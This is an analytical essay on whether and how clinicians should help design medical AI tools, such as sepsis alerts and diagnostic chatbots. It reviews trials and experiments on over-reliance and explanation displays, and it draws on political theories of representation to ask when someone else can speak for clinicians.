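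The written records clearly improved. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had AI Consult, with odds ratios of about 1.7 for each. But the researchers found no clear difference in particular decisions, such as whether feverish patients got the right antibiotics or malnourished children got a referral. Some of these groups were small, but the results are consistent with the suspicion that AI Consult improved notes more than care.

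Clinicians also followed only some of the tool's advice. The experts examined 1,000 of its red alerts, the most serious kind, and rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's choice was unjustified in 72% of the cases. The trial took place after Penda's redesign, but it added no incentives like those Penda had used in the earlier rollout. Both studies compared AI Consult with no AI tool, so they don't show what the clinicians' feedback contributed to it.

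### A comparison that used simulated patients

A Chinese project came closer to comparing ways of making an AI tool. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes PreA, a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms before they see a hospital specialist, then writes the specialist a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Patients, carers, nurses, doctors and hospital administrators from eleven provinces helped design it.

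In a trial with 2,069 patients, specialists spent an average of 3.1 minutes with patients who had used PreA on their own and 4.4 minutes with those who had not used it. The specialists also rated care coordination much higher for the first group. Basu (2026), in *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, points out that specialists received only the age and sex of patients in the control group, so almost any report would have seemed an improvement. The consultation times also exclude the time patients spent answering the chatbot. The trial did not measure whether specialists diagnosed patients more accurately.

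The design methods were compared before the trial, using virtual patients. The co-designed chatbot did better than the same model further trained on recordings of local consultations. The retrained model reproduced the local doctors' bad habits, offering no diagnosis in 30% of cases and failing to suggest a needed test in 39%.

This finding is a good reason not to train a model on whatever doctors currently do. It is less informative about co-design, because the comparison was with a model that imitated local practice. Engineers working from clinical guidelines might have avoided the same bad habits without consulting anyone. Basu calls the finding "hypothesis-generating" and asks for comparative studies, which seems right.

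Published claims about co-design sometimes go further than the trial behind them. In *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,113 people to a consultation with or without preparatory e-learning. Those who got the e-learning scored higher on health awareness, 2.95 against 2.34. In *Building a primary care chatbot with people, not for them*, the team credits "our co-designed system" with the improvement. The trial shows that the e-learning helped, but not that co-design did, because e-learning written without community members might have worked too.

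### A trial that would answer the question

To learn what users contribute, researchers would have to keep the model the same and vary who helps design everything around it. With the sepsis alert, some design teams could work with ward nurses and doctors, others with user advocates speaking for the staff, and the rest with neither. The teams with neither would still get the published research on what clinicians want. Otherwise, the trial would repeat the weakness of the Colorado study, in which the rival alert contained errors that anyone careful could have fixed.

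All the teams would need the same budget, the same deadline and the same number of chances to revise. Each approach would also need several teams. If only one team worked with nurses and it happened to include the best designer, there would be no way to separate the effect of working with nurses from the designer's skill.

The researchers would then have to decide what the teams may change. If every team has to use the same alarm threshold and alert the same person, the trial tests only the screen, where clinicians already have most influence. The trial would reveal more if the researchers fixed only the prediction model and let the teams change the threshold, the recipient and the timing as well. The results would then be harder to trace to any one feature, but the question is whether involving users produces a better system, and these choices are part of the system.

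Hospitals would assign the finished alerts to wards at random. Most of these wards should have had no part in the design, because nurses may use an alert more readily if they or their colleagues helped to make it. A few wards that did take part could get their own alert, and a few others could get one designed by someone else. If the nurses' alert does well only on the wards that designed it, the benefit comes from taking part. If it does equally well everywhere, the benefit comes from what the nurses knew, and one group of nurses, or perhaps an advocate, could supply that knowledge for many hospitals.

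The main measure should be independent of the buttons, such as the share of all patients who develop sepsis who get antibiotics within a set time, whether or not an alert fired. Researchers should also count how often staff give unnecessary treatment after a false alarm, since an alert that prompts staff to act will sometimes do so wrongly. Training and coaching would have to be the same on every ward.

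Such a trial would be large. Suppose staff act on 14% of alerts from one design and 10% from another. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of alerts needed for each design is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.14 and p₂ = 0.10, this gives about 1,030 alerts for each design, or about 3,100 for all three, without allowing for clustering within wards. The Colorado trial collected 165 alerts. Detecting a difference in deaths would take far more patients, so a single hospital group could probably learn which alert its staff act on most, but not which one saves more lives.

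Some of the infrastructure for a cheaper trial of co-design may soon exist. Iscoe and colleagues plan to improve EMBED through a series of rapid randomised tests inside the records system, using measures that a 25-member group of clinicians, data scientists and others helped to choose. A hospital that can already test versions of a tool against each other would only need to commission those versions from different kinds of team.

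## When does asking clinicians lead a design astray?

A team can work closely with clinicians and still produce a worse design. The clinicians may prefer a display that misleads them, or the few who attend may be very different from the colleagues who will use the tool. Some objections to co-design apply however well a team does it. Others apply only when a team does it badly, and the team could address them by recruiting differently, paying participants or acting on what they say.

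### Liking a display and deciding well with it

Co-design sessions mostly collect opinions. If a team asks nurses which of three versions of a sepsis alert is clearest, their answer will probably be right, but it won't show which version leads to the fewest mistakes. That could be a version none of the nurses liked.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), the best-known experiment on this problem, analysed answers from 199 people recruited online, none of them clinicians. Participants were shown photographs of meals and asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons, such as how much each would reduce the carbohydrates. The researchers made it misread the photograph in a quarter of the questions.

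Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first, which psychologists call cognitive forcing. They had to click to see the suggestion, answer once on their own before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. Another group had no AI.

| When the AI was wrong | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
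| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participant chose the right ingredient to remove | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Participant chose the AI's wrong ingredient | 64% | 48% | – |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, though on these questions people would still have done better with no AI at all.

Buçinca and colleagues write that participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, but their detailed figures support a weaker claim. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.91 for the ordinary designs and 3.72 for the forcing designs, and average willingness to use the system often was 3.78 and 3.62. Neither difference was statistically significant, although participants did find the forcing designs more complex. The better evidence is a correlation between liking or trusting the system more and doing worse when it was wrong. Liking it may have made people careless, but people who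 missed its mistakes also had less reason to dislike it.

Forcing did not improve results overall either. Across all questions, people picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without, so they seem to have lost on the AI's good suggestions roughly what they gained on its bad ones. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people were right about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and 67% with forcing. For an AI that is wrong in a fraction e of cases, this gives

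shown at once: 0.72(1 − e) + 0.08e

with forcing: 0.67(1 − e) + 0.27e

The two are equal when e is about 0.21. Below that error rate, the design people found simpler would also have produced more right answers, though these figures are rough and people might behave differently with a better AI. A hospital would also have to weigh the kinds of mistake, since missing a case of sepsis is worse than paging a nurse unnecessarily.

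Clinicians may also be harder to mislead than people choosing ingredients online. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on diagnosing skin conditions in which explanations increased automation bias among laypeople, while experienced physicians better resisted wrong advice.

### What happened with clinicians

Experienced clinicians are not immune, though. Maia Jacobs, who led the antidepressant design project, also ran an experiment on the same kind of tool, reported in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021). In it, 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, chose drugs for invented patients. Each clinician worked through 17 cases, five without help and 12 with a recommendation that the researchers had written to look like a model's. A third of the recommendations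 were wrong. Five specialists had already rated 24 drugs for every patient, scoring the best choices 1, fair ones 0.5 and the worst 0.

| Recommendation | Clinicians' average score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.357 |
| Right | 0.384 |
| Wrong | 0.299 |
| Wrong, with a list of items from the patient's history that led to it | 0.262 |

The average over all cases with recommendations was 0.356, almost exactly what clinicians achieved alone. The small gain from correct advice, which could be due to chance, offset the loss from incorrect advice.

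The list of items resembles the chart in the first version of the antidepressant tool. The experiment compared four types of explanation, including none, and only with the list did clinicians score significantly lower on wrong advice than they did unaided. The list was not significantly worse than wrong advice with no explanation, which led to an average score of 0.298. Yet clinicians rated recommendations about equally useful whichever explanation came with them. When the advice was wrong, the list got the highest average rating, 3.48 out of 5, though the difference could easily have been due to chance. A design team that asked all 220 clinicians which explanation helped most would have had no reason to drop the list.

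In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone.

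A normal model with explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. A systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) notes that accuracy still fell by 9.1 points with them. The bias was visible in the explanations, which highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

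Jabbour and colleagues did not ask which displays clinicians preferred, so their experiment doesn't show that preferences mislead. But low bone density is a very implausible reason for a model to diagnose pneumonia, so the experiment does cast doubt on the idea that clinicians will catch a faulty model by checking whether its reasons are clinically plausible, which is what the Zurich doctors said they wanted to do.

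### Newer studies, mostly small

These experiments used simulated or older AI, and people might behave differently with today's systems. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have more mixed results, partly because few are large enough to be conclusive.

In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ten Italian clinicians favoured Shapley charts. Each judged ten real COVID-19 cases with a model's prediction of whether the patient needed hospital care. Half of the predictions were wrong, and the clinicians knew that some would be, but they agreed with 86% of all the predictions. Even if they accepted all 50 correct predictions, they must have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones.

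It is less clear that the explanations were to blame. The clinicians saw all three types of explanation before they answered and never judged a case without the AI. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done. The cases with wrong predictions seem to have been harder, so some were probably close calls.

Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, compared eight ways of explaining a diagnosis from a chest X-ray. Their 33 participants, five of whom were medical students, gave the best ratings to a box around the suspicious area with a written report. With that display, 32% of their diagnoses were still false and another 20% partly false. The plain heatmap got some of the lowest ratings and also led to the most false diagnoses, so opinion and performance agreed in that case. Participants saw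 only one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis with each display, so some of the differences may come from the X-rays rather than the displays.

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), a study from Oxford, provides the best evidence that clinicians can tell when an explanation helps them. Nine sonographers and a junior obstetrician estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days on their own, 15.7 days with a model's estimate, and 14.3 days with both the estimate and an explanation. The last improvement could be due to chance, and some participants did worse with explanations than without. But those who said afterwards that the explanations had helped were mostly the ones who had improved (r = −0.74 between the rating and the change in error).

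Other studies, however, suggest that clinicians' opinions carry some information about their behaviour, but not enough to choose a design by. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) found no correlation between how useful doctors said explanations were and how much the explanations influenced their prescribing. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites research in which clinicians said they were sceptical of AI advice but relied on it anyway. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) describes a study of 223 dermatologists in which the trust they reported accounted for at most 24% of the variation in how much they relied on the AI.

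The answers also depend on how the question is asked. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* contrasts two studies of the public. In a survey, dermatology patients ranked explainability above diagnostic accuracy, but when researchers made members of British citizens' juries choose between a more accurate system and a more explainable one for health care, 86–92% chose accuracy. The two groups may have had different preferences to begin with. Still, nurses in a workshop are likely to say yes if asked whether they want explanations, but they may be less keen if asked what they would give up for them.

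### Testing needs users too

Teams could measure how well clinicians decide with each version of a design instead of asking for their opinions. They would still need to involve clinicians, because a developer can't find out whether a display misleads nurses without showing it to nurses. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, argue that an explanation's success depends on its user and context, so checking it against a standard dataset can't replace testing it with users. They left 18 studies out of their review because the participants lacked relevant knowledge for the task.

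Such a test can be fairly realistic. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, doctors in a simulated intensive care unit decided how much fluid and blood-pressure medication to give, then saw an AI's recommendation, which was sometimes unsafe. They changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials. Researchers can use the same method to count how often doctors reject unsafe recommendations, whatever they think of the interface.

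Clinicians sometimes ask for a safer design without prompting from psychologists. Participants in the CHERIE workshop wanted to see the X-ray before the AI's diagnosis, and the Montreal physicians wanted a switch to turn the heatmap off. Both requests resemble the forcing designs, in which people form a view before they see the AI's.

But participants in the experiments were test subjects, not co-designers, so the experiments support user-centred design at least as well as co-design. They also give a team a reason to overrule the clinicians it works with. If every clinician in a workshop prefers a display that makes people miss more cases of sepsis, the team should not use it.

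### An alert that waits for symptoms

A second worry is that clinicians will trust a system only when it confirms what they already know. Bienefeld and colleagues write that, at another hospital, developers had to deliberately delay sepsis alerts until symptoms appeared, because clinicians trusted the system only then. If so, involving clinicians removed much of the system's value, since a prediction is most useful before anyone can see that the patient is ill.

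The original study makes a more modest claim. In *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 doctors and nurses who used a sepsis system called TREWS at an American community hospital. Clinicians and the hospital's quality and safety team had given the developers early feedback, and the hospital's version sent an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction. Henry and colleagues think this delay "likely contributed" to clinicians' trust, but they could not show that trust depended on it because they had no group using a version without the delay. The clinicians gave other reasons for trusting TREWS, including experience with it, recommendations from colleagues and the chance to question its developers.

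The study also didn't measure how much harm the delay did. Suppose the 71-year-old woman's score reaches 30% at midnight, but nothing shows that her organs are failing until four in the morning. The four-hour delay could matter a great deal, or a nurse alerted at midnight might have seen a comfortable patient, dismissed the alert and paid less attention to the next one. Even with the delay, Henry and colleagues found that clinicians at five hospitals confirmed sepsis in only 38% of the alerts they evaluated over two years. Earlier alerts would probably be wrong more often. Some clinicians also worried that regulators might use such systems to standardise care, and that patients would then get treatment they didn't need.

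However, staff in those hospitals entered an evaluation for 89% of TREWS alerts, while Henry and colleagues report that users of most such systems respond to 6% to 45% of alerts. If staff respond to a late alert, it may well do more good than an early one they don't respond to.

In the interviews, clinicians also said they might act on alerts before symptoms appeared if a clinical trial supported doing so, or if they had dismissed alerts and later seen those patients develop sepsis. A hospital could record early alerts for a few months without showing them to staff, then tell staff how many of those patients developed sepsis. If most did not, the clinicians were right to want the delay.

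Asking clinicians can lead even a well-run project astray, because they bring their existing beliefs to any workshop and are often invited for those beliefs. In the Australian interviews for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, seven of the 14 participants wanted explanations that matched their own thinking, one of them because it "fits with my ground truth". But four were open to a plausible explanation that challenged their view. The danger is greatest when clinicians' comfort is the only evidence a team has, because the team then can't tell when a surprising prediction deserves consideration.

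### Who turns up

Doctors outnumber nurses in most published projects, and the doctors who volunteer are unlikely to be typical. Those who give up an afternoon to discuss AI are probably more interested in it than most of their colleagues. This matters because clinicians' existing attitudes to AI influence how readily they accept its advice, according to the review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*.

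In an experiment on antidepressants by Jacobs and colleagues, clinicians who knew more about machine learning rated the recommendations as more useful and felt more confident, but they made less accurate choices and followed the advice far less. Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning made choices that matched the recommendation 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not familiar with it at all. A panel of AI enthusiasts might therefore praise a tool, hardly follow it, and give the design team no idea how heavily their colleagues would rely on it.

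Some of the self-described experts may just have been clicking through, which could also explain that 5%. Picking at random from 24 drugs would match the recommendation about 4% of the time, and the researchers recruited through social media and gave each participant a $20 gift card. The Italian study found a similar pattern among far fewer participants, with the three clinicians who knew AI best agreeing with 70–80% of predictions. Its two sceptics agreed with 90%, so inviting a sceptic doesn't guarantee a critical user.

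Consulting only senior clinicians can also distort a design. The 2025 paper on arousal diagnostics cites a study in which less experienced clinicians gained the most from AI explanations and experts gained no significant benefit, so a workshop of consultants may undervalue explanations. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) argues for including students and trainees because they are the most vulnerable to over-reliance and are forming their habits now.

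Asking clinicians can also mislead designers when the participants differ from others who might use the tool. *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026) tested explanations for a tool that assesses risks to mothers' health in Bangladesh. The 14 participants preferred a combination of two explanation methods in 30 of 42 responses. All had less than five years' clinical experience, ten worked in teaching hospitals and ten had already used AI. Only two worked in rural facilities, and an experienced doctor in a village clinic might have chosen differently.

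Much of the bias towards enthusiasts comes from bad recruitment. A hospital could reduce it by drawing names from the staff rota, including night shifts, and paying for cover so that those chosen can attend, although some would still decline.

A small group of clinicians does not reliably represent the rest, because clinicians vary so much. In the Italian study, pairs of clinicians rated the same explanations for the same patients. The researchers measured their agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. No pair reached 0.4, the researchers' threshold for moderate agreement, with any of the three methods. In the ultrasound study, one participant agreed with the model on about a third of the images and two others agreed on all of them. Nothing Nicolson and colleagues knew about the participants beforehand, including age, experience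 and views on AI, predicted who would benefit from explanations. With only ten participants, they could have missed a real pattern, but a team choosing six nurses for a workshop has no better evidence for deciding whom to pick.

How much it matters whether a small group of clinicians is typical depends on what the team wants from them. One nurse can point out that an alert goes to a surgeon who is in theatre all morning, and if she is right, it doesn't matter how typical she is. But six nurses can't tell a team which of two displays 300 nurses will use more safely. Small groups are good for discovering problems but poor for choosing between options, yet developers often ask them to choose.

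### Approval for decisions already made

Sometimes a design team involves people mainly so that it can say it did. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) call this "participation-washing". They compare it to city planning, where some authorities require developers to hold workshops before they approve a project. The workshops can become a performance in which experts ignore what residents say. Delgado and colleagues report that other critics use the term "pseudo-participation" when people can only select or evaluate choices that others have already defined.

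Suppose six doctors choose between two layouts for a sepsis alert, and the hospital then announces that clinicians designed it. If a nurse later complains that the alert's threshold is too low, managers may tell her that her colleagues approved the system, even though they never discussed the threshold. The consultation has made her complaint easier to dismiss. Without it, the managers would at least have had to defend the threshold as their own decision.

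Rules that require developers to involve clinicians could make token consultation more common, as similar rules did in city planning. If a developer must show that clinicians support a product before selling it, the cheapest way is to convene a friendly panel at the end of development.

Sloane and colleagues also object that participation can be extractive, meaning that a company takes people's work and keeps the benefits. Users supply data, correct errors and work around a system's faults, often without pay or even knowing that they are contributing. A nurse who labels old records for the sepsis model during her break could be an example. *Power to the People?* (2022) describes an earlier case. Large American companies adopted participatory design for office technology in the 1970s and 1980s and got better products, but the method did not necessarily benefit participants and was very unlikely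 to give them more power.

Most of this criticism is about participation done badly, as the proposed remedies show. Sloane and colleagues want developers to treat participation as work, with consent and compensation, and to tailor each consultation to its setting. For projects that claim to pursue justice, they want real, long-term partnerships. They also propose a database of design failures, especially failures of participation, so that others can learn from them. Their paper is an argument with examples from many fields, and it doesn't measure how often medical projects make these mistakes.

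Software companies make money by selling the same product to many customers at little extra cost, whereas participation depends on particular people in a particular place. A vendor might work closely with nurses at one hospital and then sell the alert to 200 others, where nobody had a say. Sloane and colleagues doubt that products made under these conditions can be just. This is a serious problem if the reason for co-design is that staff have a right to shape their work, because the nurses at the first hospital can't exercise that right for staff at the others. It matters less if the goal is only a better alert, because much of what the first nurses knew will be true elsewhere.

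A team can avoid tokenism without handing over control of the design. Before inviting anyone, it can write down which decisions are still open, and afterwards it can tell participants what changed and why it did not adopt their other suggestions. If only the layout is open, the team can run a usability test and describe it as one. It is legitimate to spend half an hour checking whether a nurse can read a chart, as long as nobody later claims that she helped decide the purpose of the alert.

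### Time away from patients

Even excellent co-design takes clinicians away from patients. It is hard to find good figures on how much time it takes or what happens on the ward meanwhile. A rough calculation shows when co-design would be worthwhile.

Suppose ten doctors and nurses attend five three-hour workshops on the sepsis alert, which takes 150 hours of their time. The finished alert pages staff on two wards ten times a day, and each page takes five minutes to deal with, or about 300 hours a year in total. If the workshops lead to a design that avoids half of those pages without missing any patients, they save about as much staff time in a year as they took. If they only turn a bar chart into a ranked list, the hospital has probably wasted most of the 150 hours.

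The comparison favours involving clinicians in decisions about an alert's threshold, recipient and timing, because these determine how much work the alert creates. Most projects instead spend clinicians' time on the display.

Testing performance also takes clinicians' time. Buçinca and colleagues used laypeople and a task about meals because experts such as clinicians are "notoriously challenging and costly" to recruit. If 220 clinicians each spend half an hour on an experiment like the antidepressant one, the total is 110 hours, not much less than the five workshops took. So a developer who measures clinicians' decisions instead of asking for their opinions may save them very little time.

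Much also depends on who bears the burden. The ward that lends its nurses is short-staffed that afternoon, while the vendor and its other customers get most of the benefit. The vendor could pay for replacement staff, but if the hospital can't find any, a patient may wait longer for pain relief because her nurse is in a workshop. It is then reasonable to ask whether somebody else could have gone in the nurse's place.

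## Can people's interests be represented when they are absent?

Parliaments exist because most citizens can't attend, so political philosophers generally accept that absent people can be represented. They disagree about what makes someone a representative and when representatives need to share the experiences of the people they speak for. An outsider can represent a group well if the group already knows what it wants and can check what the outsider did. The case for sending one of the group's own members is stronger if the group hasn't yet worked out its interests or distrusts the people making the decision.

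### Four kinds of representation

Most modern discussion starts from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which describes representing people as making them "present again". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sets out the four kinds that Pitkin distinguished:

- *Formalistic* representation depends on procedure. People authorise the representative, for example by electing her, and can hold her to account, for example by voting her out.
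- *Descriptive* representation depends on resemblance. The representative looks like the people she represents or has had similar experiences.
- *Symbolic* representation depends on acceptance. The representative stands for the group in the eyes of its members.
- *Substantive* representation depends on what the representative does. She acts in the group's interest.

Someone can represent people's interests without being one of them or answering to them at elections. In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, Mansbridge (1999) describes Birch Bayh, a US senator for Indiana who in 1970 championed the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have written equality between the sexes into the US constitution. Most of the campaigners who consulted him could never have voted for or against him, because they were not from Indiana. He was a man, and they distrusted him. But he was arguably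 the amendment's strongest supporter among progressive senators, and he suggested a wording that Mansbridge thinks would have cleared up an uncertainty that later helped to defeat the amendment. If Mansbridge is right, Bayh represented these women substantively, but in hardly any other way.

Pitkin was wary of resemblance because people can hold a representative to account for what she does, but hardly for what she is.

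### Wishes and interests

People sometimes want things that are bad for them, so a representative has to decide whether to follow their wishes or their interests. A delegate does what her constituents ask, whereas a trustee does what she thinks is best for them. Edmund Burke argued for trustees in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative who followed their opinion instead of his own judgement would be betraying them.

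Pitkin thought each side was partly right. On her account, representing people means acting in their interest "in a manner responsive to them". A representative doesn't have to carry out every wish, but she must treat people as capable of judging for themselves and shouldn't be persistently at odds with them. If she goes against their wishes, she can at least explain why. In later work described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mansbridge points out that accountability can mean giving reasons as well as facing punishment.

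The difference between a delegate and a trustee matters for medical software. In the antidepressant experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, clinicians did worst when wrong advice came with a list of items from the patient's history, yet they rated that display no lower than the others. A delegate voicing clinicians' preferences would have had no reason to oppose the list. A trustee who knew the results would have argued against it, and a responsive trustee would also have shown the clinicians their scores.

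But appeals to people's "interests" can also be an excuse for ignoring them. A vendor could defend almost any sepsis alert by saying it is in the nurses' interest, since nurses want their patients to live. Philosophers have no agreed definition of interests that would settle whether the vendor is right, and political scientists often study stated preferences instead. Brian Barry defines a policy as being in someone's interest if it increases their opportunities to get what they want, whatever that turns out to be. On that view, a representative who isn't sure which alarm threshold the nurses will prefer should press for one that the ward can change later.

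### Interests that nobody has worked out yet

Anne Phillips, a British political theorist, contrasts a politics of ideas with a politics of presence. In a politics of ideas, a parliament is representative if its members voice the range of opinions that voters hold, whoever those members are. In a politics of presence, it also matters who the members are.

Phillips (2000), in *Democracy and the Representation of Difference and The Politics of Presence*, accepts that a well-informed agricultural expert could represent farmers' interests, but finds it much less plausible that a male expert on gender could represent women's perspectives. A perspective is how things look from a particular position, and she doubts that an outsider can investigate it as they could an interest. She also argues that if a group has long been shut out of decisions, a process that still doesn't directly involve people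 with the relevant experience will be paternalistic, and its results will almost certainly be skewed.

The more a representative has to use her own judgement, the more her experience will affect the result. If she only carries out a programme that voters have already approved, it hardly matters who she is. But when people have not yet formed a view on something, they can't give her a programme to follow, so she has to rely on her judgement.

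Mansbridge gives an example from 1993, when Carol Moseley-Braun was the only Black member of the US Senate. Another senator's amendment to an unrelated bill would have renewed a patent on the emblem of the United Daughters of the Confederacy, which included the Confederate flag. Moseley-Braun objected and defeated the amendment by persuading other senators to change their votes. The flag had almost certainly not come up in her election campaign, so a delegate who followed her voters' instructions perfectly would have let the amendment pass. Mansbridge thinks Moseley-Braun's experience as an African American led her to notice the flag and be offended by it, as most of her Black constituents would have been.

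The senators who changed their votes had no such experience, but they could act on the problem once someone had pointed it out. This example therefore supports having a member of the group present to notice problems more than it supports leaving every decision to members.

### Mansbridge's "contingent yes"

One objection to the politics of presence is that it sets no limit on which groups need their own representatives. A 1974 American law put patients and other consumers of health care on the boards of more than 200 health planning agencies. The boards had to mirror the local population, and in 1981 two critics of this requirement wrote that common sense "rebels against representing left-handers or redheads".

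Mansbridge replies that left-handers should be represented whenever their perspective is relevant to a decision, such as one about the design of surgical instruments. This doesn't always require a left-handed representative. If the issue only needs a vote, a right-handed politician can represent them if voting against their interests would mean losing the next election. Representing them in a discussion is harder because nobody knows in advance what will come up. Right-handers can still learn a great deal about left-handers by reading, talking to them and living with them.

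Mansbridge argues that in four situations, disadvantaged groups have good reason to want their own members as representatives, even if this has some drawbacks.

| Situation | What a member of the group adds |
| --- | --- |
| The group distrusts those in power | People speak more openly to her and are readier to believe her |
| Interests are "uncrystallized", meaning that people have not fully worked them out | She can respond to new issues from shared experience |
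| Others have considered the group unfit to rule | Her presence changes what people think the group is capable of |
| The group doesn't regard the institution as legitimate | Members feel that they had a part in its decisions |

Distrust was very damaging in Bayh's case. One of his young male staff reportedly called the campaigners "hysterical". The campaigners rejected Bayh's wording as too weak, and the amendment later failed to win ratification from enough states. Mansbridge believes that a powerful woman in the Senate might have persuaded them to accept Bayh's wording, or worked through the risks of the original wording with them, but this is speculation. Evidence that shared background helps communication is mixed. Mansbridge cites one study in which Black Americans were more likely to contact their representative if the representative was Black, and another that found no such effect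 among women. She concludes that resemblance helps most where the gap between groups is widest.

Mansbridge thinks the greatest drawback of being represented by someone from one's own group is essentialism, the assumption that all members of a group share some basic nature. If "a woman" can speak for women, people can easily forget that women disagree. Voters can also become less watchful because they assume that someone like them must be on their side. In *Should Workers Represent Workers?* (Mansbridge 2015), she adds that people may look at legislators' backgrounds instead of their ability and desire to promote good policies. She doesn't expect a large loss of talent if a group is underrepresented for reasons unrelated to ability. In *Contingent Yes Revisited* (Mansbridge 2023), she argues that people should put more effort into getting representatives from a group when the need is greater.

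### The dangers of speaking for others

In *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, the philosopher Linda Alcoff (1991) asks whether it is ever valid to speak for people who are unlike oneself or less privileged. She warns that speakers can't pass on someone else's view unchanged, because their own social position affects what their words mean and how listeners take them. She also warns that privileged people who speak for less privileged people can reinforce the idea that only the privileged are worth hearing, even if they mean well and get the facts right.

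Some feminists concluded that nobody should speak for others, not even a woman for other women. Alcoff disagrees. Her essay, published in German as *Das Problem, für andere zu sprechen*, describes a white male theorist invited to give a lecture. He said he didn't feel qualified to speak for the feminist and postcolonial perspectives behind his assigned topic, and talked about architecture instead. His audience, which included many white women and members of oppressed minorities, was disappointed.

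A doctor who stays silent for fear of misrepresenting the night nurses does nothing to help them. Alcoff argues that a general rule of speaking only for oneself would leave many wrongs unopposed. She also thinks nobody can follow it completely, because what people say about themselves affects how others are seen and treated. She wants would-be speakers to examine why they feel the urge to speak, how their position affects what they say, whether they are answerable for it, and what their words will actually do to the people concerned. By that last test, a doctor's speech at a meeting is easier to justify if it gets the night nurses a better alert than if it persuades managers that they needn't ask nurses anything in future.

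Wendy Salkin, whose 2024 book is about unelected representatives, identifies a problem with the strongest claims for shared experience. If only nurses could understand what nurses need, a nurse couldn't explain it to engineers, so sending her would achieve little. Anyone who thinks it is worth having her there must believe that outsiders can understand at least some of what she tells them.

### Applying the conditions to a hospital

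These theories are mostly about disadvantaged groups and legislatures, not hospital doctors and design teams. Mansbridge's four situations are still useful for deciding when a hospital should put clinicians on an AI project instead of sending someone to speak for them.

Clinicians who have never used an AI tool usually have not yet formed their interests in how it should work. In both the Zurich and the antidepressant projects, what clinicians wanted from explanations changed as they saw more of the tool. An advocate who had carefully written down their first answers would still have misrepresented what they came to want.

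Suppose that in a meeting about the sepsis alert, an engineer suggests recording how quickly each nurse answers a page. The ward hadn't considered this when it discussed what it wanted. An outsider might welcome the figures as useful safety data, but a nurse would probably ask at once who would see them and whether they would show that she was busy with a dying patient. In Eindhoven, clinicians rejected a similarly unexpected proposal to let an unfinished algorithm choose who got the suicide questionnaire.

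However, a nurse has experience of the ward but not of the tool. If she has never seen one like it, she may misjudge how she will feel about it after a month. A colleague who has used a similar alert at another hospital might represent her future interests better than she does.

Clinicians' presence is also more valuable when they distrust managers or vendors. Nurses have some reason to suspect that an alert will be used to monitor them, since Penda Health told its clinicians how their rates of unresolved warnings ranked against their colleagues'. Nurses who suspect this may not tell a vendor's employee that they silence alarms on a busy night. They might tell another nurse, though probably not one whom management picked for being agreeable.

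Mansbridge's other two situations fit nurses better than doctors. Few people have thought doctors unfit to make decisions in hospitals, whereas Rambach and colleagues describe a long-standing hierarchy that ranks nursing knowledge below medical knowledge. Giving a nurse a real say over the alarm threshold might change what doctors and engineers think nurses can decide. Mansbridge cares even more about this effect on the powerful than about encouraging the group itself. Her conditions therefore give nurses a stronger claim than doctors to be there in person, although published projects involve doctors far more often.

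Someone else can represent a need that is well known and stable. For example, radiologists read scans in dim rooms and need text that is legible there without glare. An engineer can test for this by turning off the lights and looking at the screen. The need is unlikely to change during the project, radiologists have no reason to hide it, and anyone can check whether the team met it. An engineer who represents radiologists in this way is much like Phillips's expert speaking for farmers.

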